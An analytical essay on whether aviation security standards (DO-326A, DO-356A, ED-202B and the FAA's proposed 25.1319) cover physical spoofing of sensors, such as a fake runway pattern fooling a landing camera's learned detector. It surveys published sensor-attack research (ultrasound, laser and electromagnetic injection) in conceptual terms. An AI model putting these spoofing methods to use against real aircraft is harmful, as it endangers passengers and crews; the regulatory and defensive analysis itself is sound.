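# "Intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" in DO-326A and the physical spoofing of sensors

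## Why aircraft certification has a separate security process

Before an airliner may carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the design is safe. Most of that work concerns accidental problems, such as worn parts, software mistakes and crews misreading displays. Since the mid-2000s, regulators have also asked makers of large airplanes to show that an attacker cannot endanger the aircraft through its electronics. The standards for this security work, the best known of which is DO-326A, cover only one kind of threat, "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" (IUEI).

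Suppose an airliner uses a camera to find the runway during the approach. Software works out the runway's position from its painted markings and passes it to the autopilot. Someone lays out a large white pattern in a field short of the airport, and the software reports a runway there. Nobody has touched the aircraft, loaded anything onto it or sent it a message. The camera works and the software is unaltered, but the autopilot receives a false runway position. If this counts as an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), the maker must look for such attacks and deal with them before the aircraft is certified. Otherwise, that duty exists only if another rule imposes it.

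The software in this case is a learned detector, a program that decides from sensor data whether an object or event is present. Its makers trained it on examples instead of writing rules. They collect many images, mark the runway in each, and let a training procedure adjust the program's internal numbers (often millions of them) until its answers match the marks. In use, the detector scores each candidate and reports a runway when the score passes a threshold. It has learned whatever set the runways apart in its examples, which may not be what a pilot would go by. A pattern that a pilot would dismiss can therefore score high without any particular line of code being at fault.

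Laying out the pattern is spoofing, in which an attacker puts something where the sensor will pick it up so that the system reports something false. Jamming overwhelms the sensor with energy so that it cannot work, as a lamp bright enough to white out the picture would do to the camera. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, names both as threats to aviation's radio signals and gives the example of an attacker who transmits a fake message cancelling a flight's clearance. Spoofing is harder for the crew to notice because the sensor goes on giving output that looks normal, whereas a jammed sensor usually stops giving useful output and the crew can fall back on something else. Safety engineers already separate the loss of a function from misleading information in much the same way, and they often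 rate undetected misleading information as worse.

### How safety assessment deals with faults

Safety assessment, the older process, starts from failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, together with its effects on the people aboard. For example, a failure condition could be "the autopilot steers towards the wrong spot during landing, without warning". Engineers list these conditions and sort them by severity. A catastrophic condition normally means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths. A hazardous condition means a large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people. A major condition means a significant loss of safety margin or noticeably more work for the crew. A minor condition means a slight loss of safety margin that the crew can easily handle.

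Each class then gets a ceiling on how often its conditions may occur. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, on the guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives for this work, puts the principle simply: the more severe the hazard, the less likely the failure must be. Typical figures appear in a report by an advisory panel of manufacturers, operators and regulators that the FAA set up to consider aircraft cybersecurity, the ASISP Working Group's *Final Report* (2016). (ASISP stands for Aircraft System Information Security/Protection.)

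| Severity | Failure rate per flight hour | Assurance level for software |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ | A, plus further measures |
| Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | below 10⁻³ | D |
| No effect | no limit | E |

Software does not wear out, so the right-hand column sets how rigorously the maker must develop it, in place of a failure rate.

A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would occur about once in 330 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. No test program can measure a rate that low, so engineers calculate it, largely by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures. If each of two channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

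Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent, and an attack can make them dependent. A pattern that fools one camera will probably fool a second one that runs the same detector. Attacks also have no stable rate to put into the calculation. Their frequency depends on who wants to carry them out, what those people know about the aircraft, and whether they have seen the attack work elsewhere, so a weakness can go unused for ten years and then be exploited every week.

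### Why deliberate acts stayed outside the safety rule

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations requires an assessment of system failures on large airplanes. Other classes of aircraft have, or have had, sections with the same last four digits, and people in the field speak of "the 1309 rule". When the FAA asked the ASISP panel where to put a security requirement, the 1309 rule was one obvious place.

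The panel decided against amending the 1309 rule to cover attacks. The main objection the working group recorded was that the rule excludes "intentional failure". The panel also objected that an amendment would take a very long time, because so many parties with different views have a stake in the rule, and that including illicit acts such as terrorism would set an unwelcome precedent for later security concerns. It did not argue that safety methods cannot cope with attacks, and it granted that engineers already design and test security controls as part of ordinary systems work. The way safety analysis combines the probabilities of independent failures is a better reason for a separate method, but it is not among the recorded reasons.

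The members also discussed a middle course of treating attack as one more "particular risk". Engineers use this term for an event from outside a system, such as a lightning strike or a strong radio field, that can hit several systems at once and so defeat their redundancy. Manufacturers satisfy regulators by showing that the aircraft survives a lightning strike, not by arguing that strikes are rare. Treating attack the same way is attractive because it requires no estimate of the probability of attack. The comparison is weak because an attacker, unlike lightning, can look for the aircraft's weakest point and change methods after a failure.

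The panel described opinion on this, both inside the group and beyond it, as "strong and divergent". As a compromise, security would get its own rule, but applicants could handle it much like a particular risk. Nobody filed a dissent. The panel also let applicants choose whether to run the security analysis alongside the safety analysis or as part of it, regardless of which rule contains the requirement.

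The exclusion of intentional failure is also less firm than it sounds. In *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule for large airplanes, engines and propellers, the FAA declined to write new security requirements for small airplanes and helicopters because it considered the existing rules sufficient. For helicopters, those rules include 27.1309 and 29.1309. The Aerospace Industries Association (2025), the US manufacturers' trade body, described the same practice in its *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report*. The FAA therefore deals with attacks on helicopters partly through the kind of rule that, by the panel's account, leaves out intentional failure. These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the exclusion seems to be more a convention for large airplanes than a limit on what safety rules can do.

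### The standards and their dates

RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, writes the security standards jointly with EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment. RTCA works through its committee SC-216 and EUROCAE through its working group WG-72. Most of the documents therefore have two numbers, one beginning with DO and one with ED.

DO-326A (ED-202A) is the process standard, which specifies the security activities an applicant should carry out during development and the evidence to produce. It replaced the earlier DO-326 in the summer of 2014 and is intended for large airplanes with more than 19 passenger seats. DO-356, which followed in September 2014, provides methods for carrying out the process. DO-355, from June 2014, covers the security of aircraft already in service.

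The first methods documents, DO-356 and its European counterpart ED-203, did not agree. According to the working group, DO-356 graded a threat by how often a fleet might expect to meet it, using frequencies similar to those in safety assessment. Its scale was coarse and could distinguish a daily event from a yearly one, but not a weekly event from a monthly one. ED-203 dropped frequencies and graded the effectiveness of the protection. The panel asked the two committees to settle on a common approach, and in June 2018 they published the joint revision, DO-356A and ED-203A.

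EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), ED-202B, superseded ED-202A in October 2024. Its US equivalent is DO-326B. EUROCAE lists the main changes as a better discussion of the security process, better treatment of how to analyse modifications to an aircraft, and an accompanying questionnaire. The stated purpose is still to handle the threat of IUEI to aircraft safety. A paper of clarifications, ER-042 (RR-003 in the United States), followed in July 2026. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) describes it as answers to questions that industry often asks about the standards, with longer discussion papers on the difficult topics, which suggests that people who use the standards regularly still need help to read them consistently.

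None of the standards is free. EUROCAE charges non-members €205 for ED-202B, and outsiders know the wording mainly from passages that regulators and advisory panels have quoted.

### How a regulator makes the standards count

An industry standard is not binding until a regulator gives it a role in certification. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does this through two kinds of document. A certification specification sets the objective, and an "acceptable means of compliance" describes a way of meeting it that EASA has agreed in advance to accept. An applicant may propose another way, but then has to justify it.

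EASA added cybersecurity to its specifications in July 2020. The provision for large airplanes is CS 25.1319, and the means of compliance is AMC 20-42. Papageorgiou notes that EASA recognises ED-202A, ED-203A and the in-service standard ED-204A in AMC 20-42. ED-202A is the 2014 edition of the process standard. ED-202B has superseded it, but the newest edition is not necessarily the one with regulatory standing.

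The FAA has so far worked case by case. When a design has a novel feature that the ordinary regulations do not cover, the agency can issue a "special condition", a rule that applies to that design alone. The working group traced the first one on cybersecurity to the Boeing 787 program in 2005 and counted more than 20 over the following decade. The FAA also names the 787 as the start but dates the practice from 2009. These conditions have generally required applicants to isolate the airplane's systems from unauthorized access or protect them against it, to prevent malicious or accidental changes to the systems that safe flight depends on, and to give operators procedures to keep the protections working.

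GAO described how this works in practice in a July 2026 report. The applicant proposes a means of compliance and supplies a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant then tests a prototype to show that the protections function. The FAA sets out its detailed expectations in an "issue paper" that accompanies each special condition. It does not publish issue papers because they contain proprietary information, so the public record shows only in outline what the agency required of each aircraft. After RTCA published its standards, applicants asked to use them as their means of compliance.

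The FAA's 2024 proposal would replace this routine with a permanent section 25.1319, the same number as the European provision. In the proposal, the agency called its existing regulations, including 25.1309, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the weaknesses that come with more connected aircraft. Its examples of where these weaknesses may enter include maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport networks, satellite links, wireless sensors and the digital data in GPS signals. All the examples are routes for data. They do not include a camera's view of the ground, though the FAA did not present the list as complete. Six days later the agency published *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a separate final rule that standardises how makers of large airplanes assess system failures.

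The security rule has moved slowly. In December 2025 the Aerospace Industries Association reported that the FAA had dealt with the public comments, and expected a final rule in the second half of 2026, along with a draft advisory circular pointing to the RTCA and EUROCAE standards. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported that as of 1 June 2026 the FAA had not yet sent the rule to the Office of Management and Budget for White House review. In July, GAO still treated it as a proposal that the FAA might not finalise in its current form.

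Meanwhile, the FAA has continued to issue special conditions. It published one on that same 1 June for a Boeing 757-200 with new Honeywell electronics. Another, for a Dassault Falcon 900EX that Honeywell is modifying, took effect on 18 June, as the regulation-tracking service PRIA reported in *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* (2026).

The date of a final rule matters less for the landing camera than one might expect, because the FAA says the substance of what applicants must do will stay the same. The proposed rule uses the term IUEI, where the FAA's special conditions refer to unauthorized access from outside or inside the airplane.

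## How IUEI is defined and how the wording has changed

EASA's rule for large airplanes and the FAA's proposed rule both require protection from IUEI, so the definition of that term limits what either rule requires of a manufacturer. Since 2010, the standards committees have published four different wordings of the definition, and the FAA has added its own variant. The wordings differ on whether forged data counts as IUEI and on how they describe the attacks they exclude.

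Most of the public evidence comes from GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of technical standards, which reprints the scope sections of the documents it lists. The rest comes from regulators and advisers who quoted the definition in their own papers.

### The wordings from 2010 to 2024

EUROCAE published the first edition of the process standard, ED-202, in December 2010. Its scope section uses the term "information security threat" rather than IUEI, meaning an adverse effect on safety from human action, whether "intentional or unintentional". The action could be access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction of data or data interfaces, and it did not have to be unauthorized. The term also covered the consequences of malware and forged data, and access by other systems.

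The 2014 revision introduced the term IUEI and limited the definition to intentional and unauthorized acts. EUROCAE's ED-202A (June) and its American counterpart DO-326A (August) share one definition. An IUEI consists of "human-initiated actions" that could affect the aircraft and that target "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces". The definition now also excluded "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" and no longer mentioned forged data. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (ED-203, 2015) repeated this wording.

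RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356), published in 2014, seven weeks after DO-326A, words the definition differently. Its scope section uses electronic "interference" instead of "interaction" and keeps forged data. Its glossary, as the ASISP Working Group quoted it, defines an IUEI as a "circumstance or event", omits "electronic" before both "information" and "interfaces", and excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming". Unlike the scope section, the glossary leaves out forged data.

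RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), or DO-356A, is a joint revision of DO-356. It takes "circumstance or event" from the old glossary and forged data from the old scope section, and it replaces jamming with a new exclusion, "electromagnetic disturbance". EUROCAE's *Guidance on Security Event Management* (2022), or ED-206, uses the same wording. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2023), or F3532-23, uses it with small changes. ASTM is another American standards organisation, and its document is shorter and covers small airplanes.

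The FAA went back to older language in its 2024 proposal. It defined IUEI twice, once in a footnote and once in the explanation of proposed section 25.1319. Neither definition mentions forged data, and they word the exclusion differently.

| Document | What counts | What the attacker affects | Named as included | Named as excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROCAE, ED-202 (2010) | adverse effect on safety from human action, "intentional or unintentional" | "data and/or data interfaces" | malware, forged data, access by other systems | nothing in the definition itself |
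| EUROCAE, ED-202A (2014), with DO-326A (2014) and ED-203 (2015) | "human-initiated actions" | "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces" | malware on infected devices, "logical effects" of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |
| DO-356 glossary (2014), as quoted by the ASISP Working Group | "circumstance or event" | "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" | malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming" |
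| RTCA, DO-356A (2018), and EUROCAE, ED-206 (2022) | "circumstance or event" | "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" | malware, forged data, effects of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance" |
| ASTM, F3532-23 (2023) | "circumstance or event" | "information or system interfaces, or both" | malware, forged data, effects of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbances" |
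| FAA proposal, footnote (2024) | "circumstance or event" | "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" | malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming" |
| FAA proposal, body (2024) | "circumstance or event" | "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" | malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |

The FAA seems to have copied its 2024 definition from the ASISP Working Group's 2016 report, which quotes the DO-356 glossary on page 24. The FAA's footnote credits the definition to "RTCA Glossary page 24" and matches the report's quotation, including a bracketed letter at the start. The quoted text dates from 2014, and RTCA had replaced it before 2024, so the FAA probably did not deliberately leave forged data out.

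The omission could still cause trouble. The Aerospace Industries Association expects the FAA to issue an advisory circular pointing to the RTCA and EUROCAE standards. Applicants would then work with a rule whose official explanation omits forged data and a methods standard that includes it. They could reconcile the two by treating a forged message as an unauthorized use of an interface, which every wording since 2014 covers. But a manufacturer who wanted a narrower duty could cite the omission.

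### What the changes do

The DO-326A wording defines an IUEI as something a person does, while the DO-356A wording defines it as a circumstance or event that results from what a person did. The difference matters when the effect outlasts the action. If someone lays out the white pattern near the airport on Monday and the airliner with the landing camera flies over it on Friday, the action ended on Monday, but the circumstance lasts as long as the pattern is there. Both wordings trace the danger to a human act, so neither rules the pattern out because of the delay, though the later wording fits it more naturally.

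The later wording is also clumsier. It describes human action "resulting from" unauthorized access, which is backwards, since the access is presumably the action the committees meant.

No revision has changed the list of seven things an attacker may do: access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification and destruction. The list covers the usual aims of information security, which are to keep information secret, correct and available, but it has no term for deceiving a system that is working as designed. "Forged data" partly fills this gap, because forgery can supply something false without altering anything already in the system. Its presence in some wordings and absence from others is therefore the most important difference between them for anyone concerned with spoofing.

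The word "electronic" no longer appears in the body of the definition, but it remains in the term. Supporters of a broad reading can point out that the 2018 text covers "information" of any kind, but the interaction itself arguably still has to be electronic. How far "information" and "interface" extend is a separate and harder question.

The 2014 definition counted only the "logical effects" of external systems on aircraft systems. Engineers use "logical" for what travels as data or commands, as opposed to heat, force or raw electrical energy. DO-356A refers to effects without the word "logical". That wording alone would cover a ground transmitter that disables a receiver through sheer power, but the exclusion for electromagnetic disturbance rules out this case.

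"Disturbance" is broader than "jamming". Jamming is deliberate, whereas a disturbance could be almost any unwanted electromagnetic effect, even a single pulse. The 2018 revision therefore narrowed the definition by excluding disturbance rather than just jamming, but it also widened the definition by naming forged data. A forged radio signal could count as both forged data and a disturbance, and the definition has no rule for which takes precedence.

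ASTM's practice supplies every definition an applicant needs and lists the DO-326A family only as additional information. Its IUEI definition differs from DO-356A's mainly in dropping "aircraft" before "system interfaces". The practice is about intentional acts, and it defines an "actor" as having malicious intent, but a "threat source" may also be a situation that could "mistakenly trigger a vulnerability". That wording appears to be left over from a time when accidents counted. The practice also leaves out functions that rely on trusted outside services such as satellite navigation. ASTM's public description of the newer edition, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2025), repeats the earlier statement of what the practice covers but does not reproduce the definitions.

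### "Such as" against "or"

The FAA's two versions of the exclusion differ only slightly, but the difference could decide a case. The footnote uses "such as", which makes electromagnetic jamming an example of a physical attack. A jammer does not touch the aircraft but sends energy through the air into an antenna built to receive it. If this is a physical attack, then a physical attack does not require contact or damage, and the exclusion may cover anything that reaches a sensor in the same way. A maker could argue from the footnote that the pattern in the field is also excluded, because it sends light into a camera built to receive light.

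The body of the proposal uses "or", which lists jamming separately from physical attacks. If the FAA had already considered jamming a physical attack, it would not have needed to name it. On this reading, "physical attacks" can keep its ordinary sense of striking, cutting or tampering, and jamming is excluded only because the FAA listed it. The FAA did not list spoofing, so an official could argue from this version that the exclusion does not cover the pattern, and that whether the pattern counts as IUEI depends on the rest of the definition.

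Neither argument is conclusive, but the wording changes which side has more to explain. Someone defending a broad duty could accept "such as" and reply that jamming is an example of brute energy, so the excluded class contains only attacks that overwhelm a sensor. If the defender of a narrow duty accepts "or", they could still reply that spreading cloth in a field is clearly a physical act.

"Or" is better supported, appearing in ED-202A, DO-326A, ED-203, DO-356A, ED-206 and the ASTM practice. "Such as" appears only in the DO-356 glossary and in the working group's report and the FAA's footnote, which repeat it. However, the FAA says in that footnote that it is defining the term "for purposes of this rulemaking". The simplest fix would be for the agency to use one version in the final rule.

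### Which wording belongs to ED-202A

EASA's means of compliance, AMC 20-42, recognises both ED-202A and ED-203A, so European applicants need to know what each contains. Public sources appear to disagree about which wording ED-202A uses. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020), which answers comments on the agency's cybersecurity proposal, quotes the "human initiated actions" wording as ED-202A's. ED-206 refers to ED-202A as the guidance that treats security concerns as IUEI, and then gives the later wording, which includes forged data.

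The two most likely differ because ED-202A has kept its 2014 text, while ER-013, a glossary, follows the 2018 one. GlobalSpec's reprint of the ED-202A scope section matches EASA's quotation, and EUROCAE credits the wording in ED-206 to ER-013, not ED-202A.

If so, AMC 20-42 relies on two definitions. The one in ED-202A excludes jamming and does not mention forged data, while the one in ED-203A, the European twin of DO-356A, includes forged data and excludes electromagnetic disturbance. According to one commenter, a note in EASA's proposal traced the term to section 2.1 of ED-203A, but the agency told two other commenters to look in ED-202A. EASA did not say in its replies which text governs when they conflict.

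The available descriptions of the newer documents do not settle it either. EUROCAE's list of the main changes in ED-202B does not include the definition, though it may not cover every change. ER-042, the paper of clarifications from July 2026, might contain an explanation, but neither EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026), which announced it, nor Papageorgiou's notice for EASA lists its topics.

### The objections EASA received

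EASA's proposal drew 287 comments from 32 organisations and individuals. Several concerned the definition, and EASA did not change it in response to any of them.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, complained that EASA used the term throughout the proposal without clearly defining it. The association wrote that if EASA meant the ED-203A definition, it should state the exclusions openly and evaluate them. It recalled "a lot of discussions" about the scope of IUEI while the committees were drafting ED-203A. It said the committees had excluded jamming, although jamming could still be a major threat to products or parts "taken separately". EASA did not accept the comment and replied that the definition was the consensus of the ASISP Working Group and of joint discussions within EUROCAE and RTCA.

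That reply explains where the exclusion came from but does not address the pilots' point. They wanted EASA to state plainly what the definition left out and to consider how much that mattered; they had not asked it to add jamming. The published scope of the 2018 methods standard excludes "electromagnetic disturbance" without using the word "jamming", but the pilots' association assumed in its comment that the exclusion covered jamming.

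The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) objected to the words "intentional" and "unauthorised". It argued that the term excludes accidents and attacks through authorised access, such as those by an insider or through a hijacked account, although security specialists normally consider both. It was also unsure whether "intentional" applies to malware that spreads on its own and damages whatever it happens to reach. The CAA suggested that EASA either refer to all interactions, intentional or not and authorised or not, or define IUEI so that any malicious interaction counts as unauthorised, however the attacker carries it out. EASA rejected the comment and referred the CAA to section 2.2.4.1 of the working group's report.

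Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft maker, had found a contradiction in EASA's proposal. One passage attributed malfunctions to *intentional* unauthorised interaction, while another said that people could trigger such interactions "either intentionally or unintentionally". Bombardier asked EASA to change the first passage to "intentional or unintentional" to match the second. EASA refused and quoted the ED-202A definition. That definition does little to settle the question, because its body does not contain the word "intentional", and a mechanic who plugs in an infected device by mistake has also initiated an action. In every version since 2014, the requirement of intent depends on the first word of the term and whatever explanation accompanies it.

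The CAA and Bombardier were in effect asking to restore part of the 2010 definition, which covered unintentional acts and did not require an act to be unauthorized. Later definitions covered only acts that were both intentional and unauthorized. In its replies, EASA gave no reason for this narrowing except that the groups involved had agreed to it.

John Connolly of the consultancy Atkins objected that the proposal treated IUEI as the only source of threat. He suggested adding guidance with a two-by-two grid that classified acts as intended or unintended and as malicious or non-malicious. In a separate comment, he wrote that a cyber-attack may "deceive, deny, destroy, degrade and/or disrupt" an aircraft's systems. Of these verbs, only "deceive" is missing from the official list. EASA noted both comments. It replied to the first by saying where the definition could be found, and to the second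 by pointing to a parallel proposal on how aviation organisations manage security.

Bryn Jones commented that radiation from space can upset aircraft electronics and that the result may look no different from an attack. Because the definition requires a human cause, investigators could face identical malfunctions, only some of which are IUEI. EASA also noted this difficulty.

In its draft of AMC 20-42, EASA told applicants to assess their systems against "security threats". The FAA asked EASA to write "IUEI" instead, on the ground that cybersecurity concerns the information data network and not physical security. EASA agreed, which made IUEI central to the document. This is the clearest sign in the exchange that the regulators understood the term narrowly. However, the FAA's remark was a consultation comment about security in general, not a definition of IUEI, and it did not address sensors.

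### How the working group explained the term

The passage EASA referred the CAA to explains the term word by word. The ASISP Working Group used "intention" to mean that the event starts with somebody's deliberate act, which distinguishes it from equipment failures, software errors and human mistakes. The deliberate act need not be the last in the chain. If someone unknowingly inserts an infected USB device into an aircraft system, the relevant intention is that of the person who wrote the malware. The same applies to malware from outside aviation that ends up on a maintenance computer because its user downloaded the wrong file. This largely answers the CAA's question about software that spreads on its own.

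An event is "unauthorized" if the system's definition or function does not permit it. Permission applies to the act, so an insider with a valid password can still commit an IUEI. The group's examples include using access rights to gain further privileges and deliberately installing a system in a way that undermines its security. This is close to the CAA's second remedy. EASA rejected the CAA's wording, but the pages it cited in support back up much of the CAA's point. Pure accidents are excluded, so a configuration mistake or software defect that creates a weakness is not an IUEI, but an attempt to exploit that weakness is.

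The group gave "electronic" the narrowest meaning. It used the word to distinguish the interaction from a physical attack, and said readers should think of it as "digital in nature". Malware that makes a function fail is an electronic interaction, but hitting the equipment with a hammer is not. The group also specified that "electronic means digital, not electrical", so an analog attack on digital hardware does not count, but a digital attack through an analog connection does. On this reading, the definition excludes a voltage spike that burns out a computer but includes a malicious command sent as audio tones over a radio.

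Nineteen examples of IUEI follow, most of them familiar from office networks, such as port scans, stolen identities and malware that waits for a trigger. Flooding a data bus with traffic until it stops working counts as IUEI, although it affects the bus roughly as jamming affects a receiver. Unlike jamming, the flood is digital. The spoofing examples involve impersonation, in which an attacker mimics a real system to deceive an authorized user or poses as a trusted machine to get inside a protected part of the network. A twentieth entry excludes electromagnetic pulses from the term.

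The maker of the landing camera could find support here for either answer. The first example on the list is misuse of a system's designed functions to cause harm, and laying out the pattern resembles that. The group also wrote that any attempt to use a vulnerability to modify a system's integrity is an IUEI, without saying how the attempt must reach the system. It excluded only a "purely physical attack", so a partly physical attack might still count.

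The case for leaving the pattern out is stronger. The group wrote that the ultimate purpose of the term was to cover malicious attacks "that occur through digital means", and the light from a piece of cloth is not digital when it enters the lens. The group meant this as a general principle for doubtful cases, and nearly all the examples involve an attacker who deals with the aircraft's systems as computers. But the group was explaining the DO-356 glossary text in 2016, so its explanation does not address "forged data", the phrase that RTCA and EUROCAE added to the definition two years later.

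## Whether a sensor's view of the world is information or an interface

Under the 2018 wording, an attacker commits an IUEI by interfering with "information and/or aircraft system interfaces". The white pattern in the field counts only if the camera's view of the ground is information or the camera's opening is an interface. The answer may differ between parts of the system, so it helps to list each step from the ground to the autopilot.

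### From the scene to the decision

Call the scene s. It includes the runway, the field and anything lying in the field. Light from the scene, r(s), reaches the lens, and the camera turns it into an array of numbers, y:

y = h(r(s)) + noise

The function h describes how the camera responds to light. The noise is anything else that affects the numbers, such as small errors caused by heat in the electronics. The detector then computes a decision, f(y), which here is either "runway" or "no runway". The same description applies to other sensors. For a microphone, r is sound. For a radio receiver, r is the wave at the antenna and y is the decoded message.

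An attacker's influence can enter this path at four points.

| Entry point | What the attacker does | Example | Where the first error appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alters data after the sensor has digitised it | Hidden software swaps the camera's image for another | In the image data, y |
| B | Sends a forged radio message in a format the receiver expects | A transmitter sends the aircraft a false runway position | In the message, which the receiver decodes correctly |
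| C | Aims energy that carries no message at the sensor, such as light or sound | A projector shines a runway outline into the lens | In the light, r, or in the camera's response to it |
| D | Alters an object or surface in the scene | Someone spreads white cloth in a field | In the decision, f(y) |

The last column explains much of the difficulty. When hidden software swaps the image, the aircraft holds false data before the detector runs. With the cloth, the data is accurate up to that point. The image correctly shows a bright pattern in the field, and the detector draws the wrong conclusion from it.

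Swapping the image (A) is clearly an IUEI, because it modifies information inside the aircraft. A forged message (B) easily fits the phrase "forged data", although ASTM's practice leaves satellite navigation to other rules. The dispute is over whether aimed energy (C) and altered objects (D) count as IUEI.

*Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (Kim, Narendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of A. The team, which includes Boeing researchers, recorded the inputs and outputs of the software that estimates a drone's position and trained a neural network to imitate it. They used the network to find false sensor values that would pull the drone off course without setting off its anomaly alarm, then inserted those values between the sensors and the estimator. They did not study physical spoofing because it needs special hardware or a line of sight to the target, which limits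 how widely an attacker can use it. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but the need for a line of sight does little to protect a landing camera, because airliners follow predictable paths to the runway and anyone standing under those paths can see them.

### Signals a sensor is built to measure

Research on analog sensor security covers aimed energy (C) in more detail than the public aviation documents do. The basic problem is that a sensor cannot check where its input came from. According to *Sensor Security* (2022), a review of the field, the signals around a sensor are analog and unencrypted, so the sensor converts fake signals as readily as real ones. The controller that receives the sensor's output cannot authenticate it either.

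Researchers in this field distinguish in-band signals, which a sensor is meant to measure, from out-of-band signals, which it picks up by accident. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) defines an out-of-band attack as a manipulation of "interfaces not intended for communication" that makes the digitised value differ from the true physical one. Shining infrared light into a camera that should record only visible light qualifies, as does playing ultrasound to a microphone meant for speech. Holding a flame to a temperature sensor does not qualify, because the sensor really is hot. For the same reason, the paper excludes visible light aimed at a camera.

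*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a label security researchers use for survey papers, divides the accidental signals further. Some are of the right physical kind but outside the intended range. Suppose an attacker plays two tones near a microphone, at 40 and 41 kHz, both far above human hearing. An ideal amplifier would multiply its input x by a constant, but a real one also adds a small term proportional to x². Squaring the sum of the two tones produces, among other things, a tone at their difference, 1 kHz, so the recording contains a sound that nobody in the room heard. Digitising can have a similar effect. A converter that takes 1,000 readings a second gives the same readings for a 1,010 Hz vibration as for a 10 Hz one, because the two have the same values at the moments it samples.

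Other accidental signals are of a physical kind the sensor was not built to measure. Sound at the right pitch can shake the moving parts inside a gyroscope, and a laser can make a microphone register a voice command. The laser light causes heating, which causes movement, and the microphone converts that movement into a voltage as it would for sound.

*SoK*, a 2020 survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, breaks h into a chain of components and treats the attacker's signal as deliberate noise added at one or more of them. It excludes attacks that change the thing the sensor is measuring. Its examples are a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, a fake finger on a fingerprint reader, melamine added to milk to raise its nitrogen reading, and the flares that aircraft drop to draw off heat-seeking missiles. In each case, as with the cloth in the field, the sensor's reading is accurate but the system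 draws the wrong conclusion from it.

These researchers' reasons for excluding altered objects (D) do not apply to the aviation term. Yan and colleagues were writing for sensor designers, who cannot fix the problem. They said that the remedy normally lies elsewhere in the system, for example in better object recognition or in combining several sensors. An aircraft maker can do both. Xiao and colleagues set aside crafted objects that fool learned software because such attacks do "not exploit sensor vulnerabilities", and they classed them as "cyber-domain security". An aviation engineer might well call the same cloth a physical attack, so specialists on each side can regard it as somebody else's subject.

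### The case that light and objects count

The argument for a broad reading is that the detector's output is information the aircraft uses, the attacker modifies it without permission, the sensor's opening is a system interface, and the definition expressly includes forged data.

It seems safe to call a sensor's output information, because the autopilot steers by it and the 2018 text no longer requires the information to be "electronic". *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights* (Martini, 2024), a set of training slides by an EASA specialist, quotes a EUROCAE glossary that defines information security as covering data in any form, "electronic, physical, etc." This gives the broad reading only limited support, because the glossary defines information security in general. For airworthiness security, the slides give a narrower text about "data and/or data interfaces". They attribute it to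 ED-202A, but it is much closer to the 2010 edition, so even EASA's own training material does not reliably show which wording applies.

A defender of the narrow reading can grant that the output is information but argue that the attacker did not modify it, since modifying something usually means changing what is already there. When hidden software swaps the camera's image, the attacker replaces a correct image. With the cloth, there was no correct output to change, because the aircraft's own computer produced the wrong answer from an accurate picture.

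Those who read the term broadly can answer that the attacker has modified the sensor's output because it differs from what it would have been without the attack. But that test would also cover someone who deliberately switches off the runway lights, since this changes the camera's output too, and few people would call that an electronic interaction with the aircraft.

Some aimed-energy attacks pass even the stricter test. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed more than 80 publications on attacks that use electromagnetic energy to disturb circuits. In their model, the voltage that a converter receives is

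V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

where V_true is the genuine signal, V_adv is what the attacker transmits, and T describes how much of it gets into the wiring and in what form. Here a true electrical signal exists inside the equipment and the attacker alters it before the converter turns it into data. This is much closer to modifying information than the cloth is, although the exclusion for electromagnetic disturbance may remove it again. The projector falls in between, since its light mixes with light from the scene before the camera has measured anything.

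Whether the lens is an interface depends on whose vocabulary one uses. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen apply the word to connections that nobody designed for communication, and Jiang and colleagues call the place where stray energy enters a circuit a "coupling interface". ASTM's practice defines the security perimeter as the boundary between an asset's "internal security context" and its environment, which includes the people outside who interact with the asset. It requires the maker to address IUEI wherever information flows inward across that boundary. A camera that points out of the airplane and feeds the autopilot seems to carry information inward in this way.

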